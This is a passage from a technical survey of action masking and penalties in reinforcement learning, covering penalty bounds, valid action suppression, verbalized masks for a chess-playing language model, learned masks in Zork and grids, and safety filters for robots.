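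At best, an agent that takes an unsafe action earns the highest reward $r_{\max}$ for $H$ steps before the penalty starts. At worst, an agent that stays safe earns the lowest reward $r_{\min}$ forever. Both returns share the factor $1/(1 - \gamma)$, which cancels, so every safe action is better than every unsafe one if:

$$r_{\min} > (1 - \gamma^H)\, r_{\max} - \gamma^H C, \qquad \text{or} \qquad C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^H} - r_{\max}$$

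A penalty of $C$ at every step is equivalent to a single penalty of $C / (1 - \gamma)$ at the moment of the violation. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the single penalty has to exceed:

| Steps from the unsafe action to the violation | Single penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 4 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 10.6 |
| 100 | 173 |

The braking robot with a top speed of 4 hits the wall at most four steps after it chooses a speed that is too high. It can collect at most four rewards of 1 in that time, so a penalty of 4.1 is enough to outweigh them. If the violation comes later, the agent can earn more first, and discounting reduces the weight of the penalty.

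This bound applies to the best policy, so an agent that is still learning can break the rule many times. To reduce these violations, Thomas and colleagues train a model of the environment from experience and let the agent practise in it for ten steps at a time, so the agent can meet many of the penalties there instead of in the environment. They tested this on four simulated robots that had to move forward without falling over or, for one robot, touching the ground with its head. Over five seeds, the method performed as well as or better than safe learning methods that don't use a model, with far fewer violations. A larger penalty reduced violations further but made reward rise more slowly.

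#### Penalties in navigation tasks

Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested penalties from 0 to 5 in a grid where an agent had to reach a goal without entering lava. A random action replaced the chosen one 25 per cent of the time. Small penalties led to unsafe policies, and large ones slowed learning. Their method sets the penalty from the agent's current value estimates instead of fixing it in advance, and it balanced safety and learning speed well.

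In another experiment, a simulated robot had to drive past several obstacles to a goal. A collision ended the episode with a reward of −1. A standard policy gradient method and two methods that treat collisions as a separate cost all earned high rewards but kept colliding. The agent with the learned penalty collided far less often but earned a lower return because it took more cautious routes. The penalty becomes reliable only once the agent has useful value estimates, so this approach does not prevent early collisions.

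#### From a large penalty to a mask

As a penalty grows, a penalised action becomes more and more like a masked one. Suppose the robot facing a wall uses Boltzmann exploration, with estimates of 2 for forward, 1 for left and 0 for right. If it has already learned the effect of a penalty on forward, its probabilities are:

| Penalty | Forward | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
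| 2 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.013 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Mask | 0 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

Masking an action by replacing its logit with −100,000,000 has the same effect as a very large penalty in this table, but it works from the first step, before any collision.

An agent that always takes the action with the highest value behaves as it would under a mask as soon as the penalty makes every forbidden action worse than the best permitted one. Increasing the penalty further doesn't improve this policy, but it can interfere with learning, as in Huang and Ontañón's harvesting task, where the most heavily penalised agents collected nothing.

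In an environment with random accidents, a very large penalty also lowers the value of sensible actions. With a penalty of 1,000, a collision risk of 0.1 per cent lowers an action's value by 1. With an infinite penalty, every action with any risk has a value of minus infinity, so an action with a 0.1 per cent risk has the same value as one with a 50 per cent risk.

### When the pressure spreads to valid actions

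Suppose a robot has a "dock" command that works only at its charging station. Early in training, the robot has not yet reached the station, so every attempt to dock fails and each update makes docking less likely. If a neural network computes the policy, the same weights determine the probability of docking at every location, so by the time the robot reaches the station, it may almost never try the command.

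Zabounidis and colleagues call this valid action suppression, and it can occur without an explicit penalty. In Craftax, the survival game they used, an invalid action only wastes a turn and earns nothing, but the policy gradient still lowers its probability if other actions earn more.

#### The argument and the bound

Their analysis uses a policy whose logits are linear in a set of features. The logit of action $a$ in state $s$ is $z_a(s) = \phi(s)^\top w_a$, where $\phi(s)$ describes the state and $w_a$ holds the weights for that action. For a neural network, $\phi(s)$ corresponds to the output of the last hidden layer. The argument has three steps:

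1. In each visited state, the expected update changes the logit of docking in proportion to $\pi(a \mid s) A(s, a)$, the action's probability times its advantage. The change is negative if docking does worse there than the policy's average.
2. The update changes $w_a$, which all states share. The logit therefore also falls at the charging station $s^*$ if the features there resemble those of the visited states.
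3. The changes in all the logits at $s^*$ add up to zero, so when docking loses, other actions gain.

With a learning rate $\eta$, update $\tau$ lowers the logit at the station by:

$$\kappa_\tau = \eta\, \phi(s^*)^\top\, \mathbb{E}_s\left[ \pi_\tau(a \mid s)\, |A_\tau(s, a)|\, \phi(s) \right]$$

If all $n$ actions start out equally likely and $K_T$ is the sum of these reductions over $T$ updates, then:

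$$\pi_T(a \mid s^*) \leq \frac{e^{-K_T}}{n}$$

With 43 actions, the initial probability is 0.023. Once $K_T$ reaches 5, it is at most 0.00016.

The bound on the suppression is exponential in $K_T$, although Zabounidis and colleagues describe the suppression as exponential in the number of training steps. Each contribution to $K_T$ includes the action's current probability in the visited states. As the agent tries the action less often there, the contributions shrink and the suppression slows.

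The proof also has a gap. It assumes that an invalid action is worse than the best valid one and concludes that the invalid action has a negative advantage, but advantage is measured against the policy's average. Suppose two valid actions have values 1 and 0, an invalid one has value 0.99, and all three are equally likely. The average is 0.66, so the update makes the invalid action more likely. Silent rejection can produce such values. The theorem therefore needs the stronger assumption that the invalid action is worse than average in the visited states.

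An entropy bonus prevents the probability from falling all the way to zero. With a bonus coefficient $\beta$, the lower limit is:

$$\exp\left( -\frac{r_{\max}}{\beta(1 - \gamma)} \right)$$

This limit is of little practical use. For the largest network in the experiments, $\beta$ was 0.002 and $\gamma$ was 0.999, so even with a maximum reward of 1, the limit is $e^{-500{,}000}$. A larger bonus gives more protection, but it also makes the agent act more randomly everywhere.

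#### Measurements and the remedy

In Craftax, the agent can descend to the next floor only if it stands on a staircase and has killed at least eight monsters there. Without a mask, the probability of choosing "descend" where it was valid fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames. It stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million frames, so the agent rarely reached the deeper floors. In the MiniHack corridor, the probability of opening a door when the agent was next to a closed one also fell, from 0.09 to below 0.001. With a mask, both probabilities stayed between about 0.5 and 1.

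These measurements fit the predicted mechanism better than they fit the exact bound. The analysis keeps the features fixed, whereas a real network changes them during training. The agents recovered once they had visited enough staircases to learn the action's value.

The remedy is to combine the two methods described earlier, masking actions during training and also training the network to predict the mask. To predict the mask, the network must represent a staircase differently from a corridor. This training reduced the correlation between the features of valid and invalid states from about 0.8 to about 0.4. In a separate test without a mask, an agent trained to predict which actions were valid still suppressed "descend" at first, but the action's probability recovered sharply between 125 and 150 million frames, as the features separated.

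The classifier did not always improve the policy when the true mask remained available. On Craftax, the return rose by about 3 points for the hybrid network, fell by about 2 for the simple one and hardly changed for the recurrent one. The method also needs correct validity labels during training. A simulator can provide them, but a designer with only a physical robot may not be able to.

### Listing the permitted actions in a prompt

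A language model can receive its mask as text. In Verbalized Action Masking (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, *VAM*, 2026), a prompt describes a chess position and lists the moves the model may choose. The model writes out its reasoning and names one move, and a program checks the answer. If the move is on the list, the reward is a score between 0 and 1 from the chess engine Stockfish. If the move is off the list or the program cannot read the answer, the model receives a fixed penalty and the attempt ends.

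The list is part of the prompt and does not directly change the model's probabilities, so the model can still output a forbidden move. The update uses the same prompt that produced the answer, so the training data always comes from the policy being improved and does not need the correction that an ordinary mask requires.

#### Removing moves to widen the search

Zhang and colleagues use the list mainly to make the model try more moves. They train it with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each reward $r_i$ with the others:

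$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

If the model gives the same move in all $G$ answers, all the rewards are equal and it learns nothing about which move is better. The training program therefore shortens the list in rounds:

1. It samples eight answers from the current list.
2. If one of them is the engine's best move, it stops.
3. Otherwise, it removes every listed move that the model has just proposed and samples eight more answers.
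4. It stops after at most four rounds and uses the answers from every round for training.

Suppose there are 30 legal moves and the model keeps choosing between two of them, neither of which is the best. The next prompt lists only the other 28, so the model is penalised if it chooses either of the two again. The removed moves are legal and may be strong, but the program bans them for the rest of that search only, to make the model try others.

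#### What the size of the penalty does here

Zhang and colleagues note that a finite penalty acts as a soft constraint and that an infinite one is equivalent to a hard mask. In their chess task, any positive penalty makes a forbidden move the worst choice, because every listed move scores at least 0 and the attempt ends after one answer.

A very large penalty can even hide the differences between permitted moves. Suppose that among eight answers, one good move scores 0.8, six weaker moves score 0.4 each, and one move is off the list. The advantages are:

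| Penalty | Good move | Weaker moves | Forbidden move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 0.25 | −2.55 |
| 100 | 0.39 | 0.38 | −2.65 |

The larger penalty hardly strengthens the training signal against the forbidden move, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which grows with the penalty. The same division removes almost all of the difference in advantage between the good move and the weaker ones, so the model would learn to avoid the forbidden moves but learn very little else about chess.

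#### Results in chess

Zhang and colleagues trained two small Qwen2.5 language models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. They first trained them on a fixed set of 100,000 chess positions and tested them on 10,000 other puzzles. With the same number of sampled answers, both models solved more puzzles when the program shortened the list than with ordinary GRPO. The smaller model with shortened lists even solved more puzzles than the larger one without them.

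They also had the models play full games against Stockfish and used a stronger setting of the engine to measure how much each move worsened the model's position. The models trained with shortened lists again made better moves than those trained with ordinary GRPO. For this test, the models were trained on positions from games against the engine, which led to better play in full games but worse results on puzzles than training on the fixed set.

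The experiments don't fully isolate the effect of shortening the list. The prompt for Verbalized Action Masking also includes advice to look for checks, captures and threats (which the prompt for ordinary GRPO lacks) and describes the permitted moves as a shortlist of promising candidates, although the program creates later lists just by removing moves the model has already tried.

The method also relies on a program that can list every legal chess move and an engine that can score each one, so the training program can identify the best move before the model starts searching. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that many other tasks have neither, and would need a program that proposes candidate actions and a less exact way to judge them.

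## Learning from experience which actions to forbid

Sometimes nobody can specify the mask in advance. A robot in an unfamiliar building has no map from which to compute a shield, and its designers may not know which floors are slippery or which doors are locked. As with penalties, they can still detect many failures after they happen. A learned mask uses these failures to block an action once there is enough evidence that it leads to them.

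The hard part is deciding how much evidence to require before banning a move. Waiting too long causes avoidable collisions, but a robot that bans a move too early may lose one it needs. Because it then stops trying the move, it never collects the evidence that would lift the ban.

### Waiting for strong evidence

*Learn What Not to Learn* (Zahavy, Haroush and colleagues, 2018) studies this problem in Zork, a text adventure game. The player types commands such as "open mailbox", and most combinations of verb and object make no sense in a given room. After a senseless command, the game prints a message such as "There are no trees to climb". Zahavy and colleagues convert these messages into an elimination signal, which is 1 if the command failed and 0 otherwise.

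Their method, action elimination, learns to predict this signal separately from the Q-values. As with the silent rejections described earlier, a command that changes nothing and brings no reward has almost the same Q-value as the best command. Zahavy and colleagues estimate that the number of samples an agent needs to tell the two apart grows in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)^5$, which is 10 billion for $\gamma = 0.99$. The elimination signal is much easier to learn because it arrives immediately after the command.

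The predictor is a linear contextual bandit, a model that estimates the immediate result of each action from a description of the state and ignores later consequences. For every action $a$, it fits a regression with coefficients $\hat\theta_a$ from the state's features $x(s)$ to the signal. The program removes the action in state $s$ only if:

$$\hat{\theta}_a^\top x(s) - \sqrt{\beta\, x(s)^\top V_a^{-1} x(s)} > \ell$$

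The first term is the predicted signal. The second is a safety margin. It shrinks as the agent tries the action in similar states, because the matrix $V_a = \lambda I + \sum x x^\top$ adds up the features of all the states where the agent has tried it. The threshold $\ell$ is the highest average signal that a valid action can have.

Suppose the robot on the 16-square grid uses this rule, with a separate feature for each square and a bumper that never errs. With $\beta = 0.5$ and $\ell = 0.6$, the values from the Zork experiments, and $\lambda = 1$, repeated collisions at the same border give:

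| Collisions | Predicted signal | Margin | Prediction minus margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| 7 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.63 |

The robot bans the move after the seventh collision. Zahavy and colleagues prove a general limit on the number of attempts at an invalid action:

$$T_{s,a}(t) \leq \frac{4\beta_t}{(u - \ell)^2} + 1$$

Here $u$ is the lowest average signal of any invalid action. For the robot, $u$ is 1 and the limit is 13 attempts. If the signal is noisy, $\beta_t$ grows with the logarithm of time, and so does the limit. The rule also has a proven probability of at least $1 - \delta$ of never removing a valid action. Both results assume that the average signal is a linear function of the features and that the program calculates $\beta_t$ from the noise level and the chosen $\delta$.

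The version for Zork meets these assumptions only approximately. A neural network learns to predict the signal, and its last hidden layer supplies the features for the regression. Because these features change during training, the program refits the regression at intervals. It also keeps $\beta$ constant. A deep Q-network then chooses among the remaining actions, and its learning target takes the maximum over the same set. Seurin and colleagues describe this restriction as the main difference from their own extra loss, which changes the Q-values but leaves every action available.

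The clearest test was a quest in which the agent had to find a troll. The agent could choose from 215 commands, of which 15 were necessary and 200 were for picking up objects. With action elimination, it did far better than an ordinary deep Q-network and about as well as an agent restricted to 35 hand-picked commands. On an easier quest with 209 commands, the agents with and without action elimination both solved the task well.

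In the full game, with 1,227 commands, the agent reached an average best score of 16 out of 350. An earlier agent with about 500 commands had scored 8.8. With a minimal set of 131 commands taken from a tutorial, the agent scored 39, and 44 after twice as much training. These were the best results on Zork at the time, but they are now mainly of historical interest. The drop from 39 to 16 shows that the learned mask was far less effective than the tutorial at narrowing down the commands. A failed command in Zork only wastes a turn, so the experiments don't test whether the method can learn from few dangerous attempts.

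### Known rules and an unlabelled state

In other cases, the designers know the rule but the program can't detect when it applies. "Drive forward only if there is no wall ahead" is easy to write, but a robot with a camera receives an image with no label for whether it shows a wall. In *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Han, Dastani and Wang (2026) have the agent learn to detect when a rule applies at the same time as it learns the task.

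One test is Sudoku with pictures of handwritten digits. The designers supply a list of statements that can be true or false, such as "the top left cell contains a 1", and a precondition for each action. Writing a 1 in a cell, for example, requires that no other cell in that row or column contains a 1. They also supply constraints on which statements can be true together. For example, a cell can't contain both a 1 and a 2. During training, the agent receives a label that indicates whether each move broke a constraint, but nobody labels the digits.

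A neural network converts the picture into the parameters of a logical circuit called a probabilistic sentential decision diagram. The circuit assigns a probability to every combination of statements, and combinations that break the constraints always get zero. At each step, the program finds the most probable combination, checks each action's preconditions against it and masks the actions whose preconditions aren't met. PPO then trains the masked policy. When the agent makes an illegal move, training shifts probability away from the combinations in which that move would have been legal.

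Because one statement can appear in several preconditions, a single failure can rule out several actions. Han and colleagues trained their agent on one recorded illegal move, which lowered the probabilities of four related actions. A version of PPO that penalizes violations lowered only the probability of the recorded move.

They compared the method with six others on 16 puzzles, with five training runs each. The table below shows the results on the largest puzzle of each kind, or the last of four for graph colouring. Each cell gives the final reward and, in brackets, the share of training episodes with at least one violation. KCAC and PLPG are earlier methods that also use logical constraints.

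| Puzzle | PPO | KCAC | PLPG | Neuro-symbolic mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, 5×5 | −5.2 (100%) | −0.5 (94.9%) | −3.3 (18.3%) | 2.7 (4.3%) |
| Ten queens | −0.6 (100%) | −0.8 (100%) | −1.6 (98.2%) | 1.0 (1.5%) |
| Graph colouring | −2.3 (100%) | 0.3 (85.4%) | −2.1 (11.2%) | 1.0 (0.2%) |
| Sudoku with images, 5×5 | −2.2 (100%) | −2.9 (88.5%) | −1.4 (53.7%) | 0.8 (2.5%) |

Across the 16 puzzles, the violation rate ranged from 0.1 to 6.1 per cent. It was highest early in training, when the network had not yet learned to read the state and the mask was often wrong. When Han and colleagues replaced the circuit with an ordinary neural network, the agent's performance became highly unstable.

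The gains are large, but these puzzles suit the method unusually well. In Sudoku, avoiding illegal moves is most of the task, because a full board without violations is a solved board. PPO also had to discover rules that the new method received in advance. For the 5×5 Sudoku with images, the designers supplied 125 statements and 782 logical clauses. Han and colleagues leave unknown or incorrect constraints to future work, but a robot in an unfamiliar building would face them.

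### Permission signals without noise

If an action is always forbidden, such as opening a locked door, one attempt is enough to find out. Q-learning with a penalty instead lowers its estimate a little after every violation, as if each one were new evidence. This averaging makes sense for rewards, which may vary from one attempt to the next. Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026) argue in *Confessions of a Masked MDP* that treating a fixed permission signal this way is a fundamental mistake, because no agent has a reason to repeat a violation it has already observed.

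Their theory, published in October 2026, covers tasks in which checking an action is slow. In civil engineering, for example, an action might be a change to a building's design, and it may take a long simulation to check whether the new design meets the requirements. Every attempt reveals an exact score, and the action is valid if the score is positive. An invalid action ends the episode. The score is a linear function of known features, $\phi(s,a)^\top u^*$, and the agent has to find the unknown coefficients $u^*$.

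Suppose a delivery robot may enter a ramp only if a score based on its battery charge and its load is positive. It first tries with a charge of 3 and a load of 1 and gets a score of 2. It then tries with a charge of 1 and a load of 2, gets −1 and fails. This gives two equations:

$$3u_1 + u_2 = 2, \qquad u_1 + 2u_2 = -1$$

The only solution is $u_1 = 1$ and $u_2 = -1$, so the robot may enter whenever its charge exceeds its load. After two attempts and one failure, it has the mask for every combination of charge and load. In general, the version space after each attempt is the set of coefficients that fit all the scores so far. An action is certified valid if its score is positive for every member of this set, certified invalid if its score is negative for every member, and uncertain otherwise.

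Every attempt at an uncertain action adds a new equation, so an agent that never repeats a certified mistake makes at most $d$ mistakes, where $d$ is the number of features. This bound depends heavily on observing the exact score. A bumper detects only whether there was a collision, and a yes-or-no signal usually leaves a range of coefficients possible.

#### The regret bounds

Reboul and colleagues measure performance by regret, the total reward the agent loses compared with an agent that used the best policy from the start. Their first algorithm, version-space optimism, assumes the most favourable mask that still fits the scores and follows the best policy for it. If this policy contains no invalid action, the agent loses nothing. Otherwise it makes a mistake and learns from it. An episode has $H$ steps with a reward of at most 1 each, so a mistake costs at most $H$. After $T$ episodes,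 the regret in the worst case is therefore at most:

$$H \min\{T, d\}$$

They also construct tasks in which no algorithm can guarantee less than $\frac{H}{4}\min\{T, d-1\}$, so in the worst case optimism is within a constant factor of the best possible.

These results assume that the agent knows the rewards and transitions. If it has to learn them too, under certain conditions the regret from learning the mask adds to the regret from learning the rest instead of multiplying it. The additional regret is at most $H$ times the sum of $\min\{T, d\}$ and a term that grows with the square root of $T$.

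#### Planning where to make mistakes

Optimism can still be wasteful outside the worst case. In a simplified version of Reboul and colleagues' example, a robot starts each 100-step episode in front of 50 doors. One is unlocked and leads to a room where the robot can earn a reward of 100. Trying a locked door ends the episode with no reward. The robot can also take a safe corridor, where it earns 98 and then reaches a panel with copies of all 50 locks.

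The optimistic robot never takes the corridor for 98, since any untried door could be worth 100. It tries the doors at the start and loses 100 each time it finds one locked. On average, it tries 24.5 locked doors and loses 2,450. A robot that walks down the corridor first and tests one lock at the end of each episode loses 2 per test, or about 50 in total.

Reboul and colleagues' second algorithm, λ-planning, finds such routes. Its plans use only certified actions until the agent tries an uncertain one, which earns a bonus $\lambda$ and ends the planned episode. The algorithm uses the smallest bonus that makes the best plan worth as much as the most optimistic estimate. In the example, the corridor plan is worth $98 + \lambda$ and the optimistic estimate is 100, so $\lambda$ is 2, the reward lost by making one test. The regret bound adds up these bonuses, each multiplied by the number of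 unknown feature directions that the episode settles.

The planned robot makes as many mistakes as the other robot, but it makes them when they lose less reward. If each failed attempt damaged the robot, both robots would suffer the same damage. Regret would not include that damage, because it measures only lost reward.

The experiments used 1,000 randomly generated tasks with 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps per episode. When the agents started without information about the mask, the two algorithms performed similarly. When they started with the mask of a similar task, both did much better, and λ-planning had lower regret except with the smallest number of features. Its advantage grew over a series of five related tasks.

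### Learning without a failure signal

All these methods need some signal of failure. In *Don't Do Things You Can't Undo* (2007), Kruusmaa, Gavshin and Eppendahl proposed that a robot could do without one by learning which of its actions it can undo and avoiding the rest. In their view, most actions that damage a robot or its surroundings are irreversible, as falling down the stairs is for a robot that can't climb back up.

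The robot was a Khepera II, a cylinder about 7 cm across with two driven wheels and eight proximity sensors. It could take short or long steps forwards and backwards and turn on the spot. The program started with a simple model in which each backward step undoes the forward step of the same length and each turn undoes the opposite turn. It tested this model by performing an action, then its supposed reverse, and comparing the sensor readings before and after.

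If an object is 8 units away and the robot drives 10 units forward, it pushes the object 2 units. When the robot drives 10 units back, it measures a distance of 10 instead of 8, so the program records that the robot could not undo this step in this situation. In open space, the readings before and after match. The program needs no definition of a collision and no information about where the sensors are or what they measure.

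Kruusmaa and colleagues compared this method with a simple reinforcement learner that received a reward for distance travelled and a penalty of 5 for each collision, which it detected from stalled motors. Both methods learned from the same movements, and both had to predict whether the next action would cause a collision. The reversibility method predicted one if the most similar recorded situation had been irreversible. The robot drove in a rectangular arena and in a triangular one hardly larger than itself:

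| Actions | Result for both methods |
|---|---|
| Forwards and backwards only | about 80 per cent correct within 200 to 300 steps |
| With turns | predictions levelled off after about 1,900 to 2,100 steps |

In the triangular arena, the reinforcement learner was slightly faster, but it also had more data. It received a signal at every step, whereas the other method could test a reversal only at every third step. The reinforcement learner's safety ratings also reflected the reward for success as well as the risk of collision. A successful long step earned 6, so the learner would rate such a step as safe even if it ended in a collision half the time.

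The robot in these tests did not use its predictions to choose actions, so it kept colliding with obstacles. The evidence that obstacle avoidance emerges comes from combining these predictions with an earlier study, from 2006, in which Eppendahl and Kruusmaa had the robot suppress irreversible actions.

The method also failed in the tests when a wheel got stuck on the uneven floor. Every action then counted as perfectly reversible because the robot always ended up where it had started, so the method predicted no collisions even though the motors were stalling. The method could also wrongly forbid a desirable action that is irreversible, such as delivering a parcel, or a harmless action that has no simple reverse. For actions without a simple reverse, Kruusmaa and colleagues suggest searching for longer sequences, such as driving around an object and pushing it back.

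Another method that needs no failure signal masks duplicate actions. Zhong, Yang and Zhao (2023), in *No Prior Mask*, group actions that lead to nearly the same next states, keep one from each group and mask the others. To find the groups, they train a network to predict from two successive states which action the agent took. If two actions have the same effect, the network can't distinguish them. Learning the mask requires no rewards, so the agent can reuse it for other tasks in the same environment.

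Zhong and colleagues prove that merging a group changes a policy's value by at most $\gamma r_{\max}\sqrt{2\epsilon}/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\epsilon$ limits the difference between the next-state distributions. The bound is very loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards of at most 1, a policy can be worth up to 100. Guaranteeing a loss below 1 then requires $\epsilon$ to be smaller than about $5 \times 10^{-9}$.

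Such a mask shortens the search but does not make it safer. At square 0 of the grid, "up" and "left" both hit the border and leave the robot in place, so the method treats them as duplicates and removes only one, which means the robot can still hit the border with the other.

### The two errors of a learned mask

A learned mask can let a harmful action through or block an action that the agent needs. The agent gets evidence of the first error when it takes the action and something goes wrong, but it gets no evidence of the second because it never tries the blocked action.

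In *A Safe Exploration Strategy for Model-free Task Adaptation in Safety-constrained Grid Environments*, Entezami, Sahebdel and Gupta (2024) studied an agent that had to reach a goal in a grid without hitting a moving obstacle. They first let it explore a 10×10 practice grid, where collisions did no harm, and trained a classifier to recognise states from which a collision could follow within two steps. In three new 15×15 grids, a hand-written safe policy took over whenever the classifier flagged a state.

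With data from Q-learning, the classifier was right 92 per cent of the time. But most states are safe, so a classifier can be highly accurate while missing many dangerous ones. Its F1 score, which combines the share of dangerous states it finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, was 0.83. If misses and false alarms were equally common, it missed about one dangerous state in six.

The agents therefore still collided, though much less often than agents with epsilon-greedy exploration. The table gives the share of 2,000 training episodes that ended in a collision, averaged over 20 runs:

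| Grid | Q-learning | With the classifier | SARSA | With the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.7% | 6.2% | 17.0% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 14.8% | 3.2% | 10.1% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 12.9% | 4.8% | 9.2% | 2.7% |

SARSA is related to Q-learning and updates its estimates with the action the agent takes next, even when that action is exploratory. Part of the improvement comes from the safe policy, which followed a hand-written plan for getting out of the obstacle's way and could wait in place, an action the other agents didn't have.

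#### Bans that remove a needed action

False alarms can do lasting damage if each one leads to a permanent ban. Suppose the grid robot's bumper goes off by mistake in 5 per cent of harmless moves, and the robot bans a move the first time it sets off the bumper. Of the 46 moves that don't hit the border, the robot will have banned 18 on average after trying each one up to ten times, and 42 after up to 50 tries each. If it bans both "right" at square 14 and "down" at square 11, it can never reach the goal again.

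A confidence threshold almost eliminates this error. Under Zahavy and colleagues' rule with the settings used above, the robot needs at least seven alarms to ban a move, and the probability that the first seven tries of a harmless move all give false alarms is less than one in a billion. However, the robot also hits every real wall seven times instead of once.

More evidence doesn't help if the environment changes. If someone stands in a doorway while the robot tries seven times to pass, all seven alarms are correct. The robot then bans the doorway, and the ban remains after the person leaves, unless the features in the regression show whether someone is there.

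#### Bans that expire

The usual remedy is to let bans expire. Wei and Ni (2018), in *Tabu Temporal Difference Learning for Robot Path Planning in Uncertain Environments*, took the idea from tabu search, an optimisation method that forbids recent moves for a limited time to avoid repeatedly returning to the same place. Their robot has to avoid obstacles and other agents and correct for disturbances that push it off course, as an underwater vehicle or a warehouse robot might. They modified both Q-learning and SARSA by adding a strategy for eliminating tabu actions and an adaptive rule for selecting actions. In simulation, the modified algorithms found collision-free paths.

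Each time a ban on a real wall expires, the robot may hit the wall again, so longer bans lead to fewer collisions. Suppose the robot would choose a blocked move 10,000 times over its working life. If each ban covers 100 of those choices, it hits the wall about 100 times. If the first ban covers one choice and each new collision doubles the length of the next ban, it hits the wall 14 times. The trade-off is that with doubling, a doorway that was blocked for a long time also stays banned for a long time after it opens.

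Zahavy and colleagues' program has this kind of expiry, although they don't present it that way. It refits the regression from a memory of limited size, so once an action's old failures drop out of that memory, the action's margin widens and it becomes available again.

Reboul and colleagues' transfer experiments suggest a more selective method. If the coefficients of the mask can change by at most $\rho$ between two tasks, the program enlarges the version space by $\rho$ in every direction. An action's score can then change by at most $\rho$ times the length of its feature vector. The ramp attempt with a charge of 1 and a load of 2 had a score of −1. With $\rho = 0.13$, that score can rise by at most 0.29, so the action stays banned. An action with a feature vector of the same length and a score of −0.1 becomes uncertain again, and the agent may retest it. This method requires exact scores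 and a known limit on the change, which a robot with a bumper cannot measure.

A designer can instead block every action until there is evidence that it is safe. This prevents the first error but makes the second one much worse, because the agent can learn about a blocked action only from similar actions that it is already allowed to take.

### The cost in harmful trials

None of these methods can learn that an action is harmful without some harmful trials, either its own or somebody else's. For the grid, with its 14 moves into the border and a bumper that never errs, the number of collisions before the mask is complete depends on the rule and on how the robot generalises:

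| Rule for a ban | Each square separately | One rule per direction |
|---|---|---|
| After one failure | 14 | 4 |
| After seven failures, as in the confidence example | 98 | 28 |

The right-hand column assumes that the robot can sense whether a border lies in the direction of its move and only has to learn that moving towards a border causes a collision. Good features prevent more collisions here than banning moves sooner does. They also spread mistakes further, because one wrong rule blocks or permits a move in every square. The collision count of an epsilon-greedy robot with a penalty never stops growing, because the robot keeps trying every move at random.

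Kruusmaa and colleagues' robot needed some 2,000 real steps without bans to learn its predictions. That was acceptable because the robot was only 7 cm wide and its motors stalled harmlessly against the wall. Entezami and colleagues moved the harmful trials to the practice grid, where the agent trained for 4,000 episodes and chose 60 per cent of its actions by exploration. Collisions there did no harm, but the classifier's accuracy on the real grid depends on how closely the practice grid resembles it. Entezami and colleagues acknowledge that many real tasks may have no suitable practice environment, and they advise against relying on their method alone in highly sensitive fields such as medicine.

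## What blocking does to exploration, convergence and the policy learned

If a ban depends only on the state, the best policy the agent can find is the constrained optimum, meaning the best policy that avoids the blocked moves. It is worse than the unconstrained optimum only if matching that optimum requires blocked moves.

The robot on the 16-square grid has 20 shortest routes from square 0 to square 15, each with three moves right and three moves down. A mask that forbids "right" in square 5 removes 6 of them, but the robot can still reach square 15 in six moves by any of the other 14. If the robot starts at square 12, however, a mask on "right" in square 13 removes the only three-move route, and the shortest remaining route takes five moves.

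A smaller action set can also speed up learning, because random exploration wastes fewer moves. A robot that starts at square 12 and picks among all four actions at random reaches the goal in three moves once in 64 attempts on average. If a mask removes every move into the border, the robot has two options at square 12 and three at each of squares 13 and 14, so it succeeds once in 18 attempts. The saving can be smaller in large systems. Zhong and colleagues cite a mask that cut an agent's training time in the video game Honor of Kings from 80 to 65 hours.

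### When a safety filter costs nothing

Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that blocking need not lower the final return if the designer would accept only safe policies anyway. Their safety filter works like the correcting shield described earlier.

Let $\Omega^*$ be the winning region, where the agent can stay safe forever. An action is safe in state $s$ if every possible next state lies in $\Omega^*$, and $\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)$ is the set of such actions. A perfect filter $\phi$ replaces an action only when it has to:

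$$\phi(s, a) = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s) \\ \text{some action in } \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The filter can be treated as part of the environment. If the filter always changes the braking robot's proposed speed 2 to speed 1 in a given state, the two actions have the same effect there. The filtered task is then an ordinary MDP with fixed transitions and rewards, so an algorithm that converges on such MDPs also converges here. The filter makes every policy safe and leaves safe policies unchanged, so the best return in the filtered task equals the best return of any safe policy in the original task.

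This result holds only if the filter blocks nothing that a safe policy could use and, like the correcting shield, stays on after training. A filter with a generous safety margin may therefore still lower the return. The comparison is with the best safe policy. If the fastest route risks a crash, the filter blocks it, and the robot is slower than it would be without constraints.

Oh and colleagues tested filters on a simulated wheeled car in two tasks, with five random seeds each. In the Goal task, the car had to reach a target without hitting four pillars or the surrounding wall. In the Circle task, it earned more reward for driving faster along a circle inside a square wall. One filter simulated taking each proposed action and then following a fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car could still reach a safe stop. With this filter, the car never violated a constraint. A second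 filter relied on a learned estimate of safety and allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred without a filter.

With either filter, the final return was at least as high as without one. On Circle, the car with the simulating filter also learned substantially faster and ended with a higher return than the unfiltered car. On Goal, learning sped up less. Oh and colleagues suggest that the Circle reward pushes the car towards the wall, so there is more unsafe exploration to remove, whereas on Goal the shortest path is often clear. The theorem doesn't explain the higher return on Circle, because the best safe policy cannot beat the best unrestricted one. The unfiltered car had probably settled on a suboptimal policy.

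### Bans that depend on the route

To prevent two right moves in a row, a fixed mask on positions would have to leave at least 7 of the grid's 60 state-action pairs untried. A sequence ban can leave the same move available on some visits to a square. Chen asks when this is enough for the robot to try everything, and sets up the problem in four steps:

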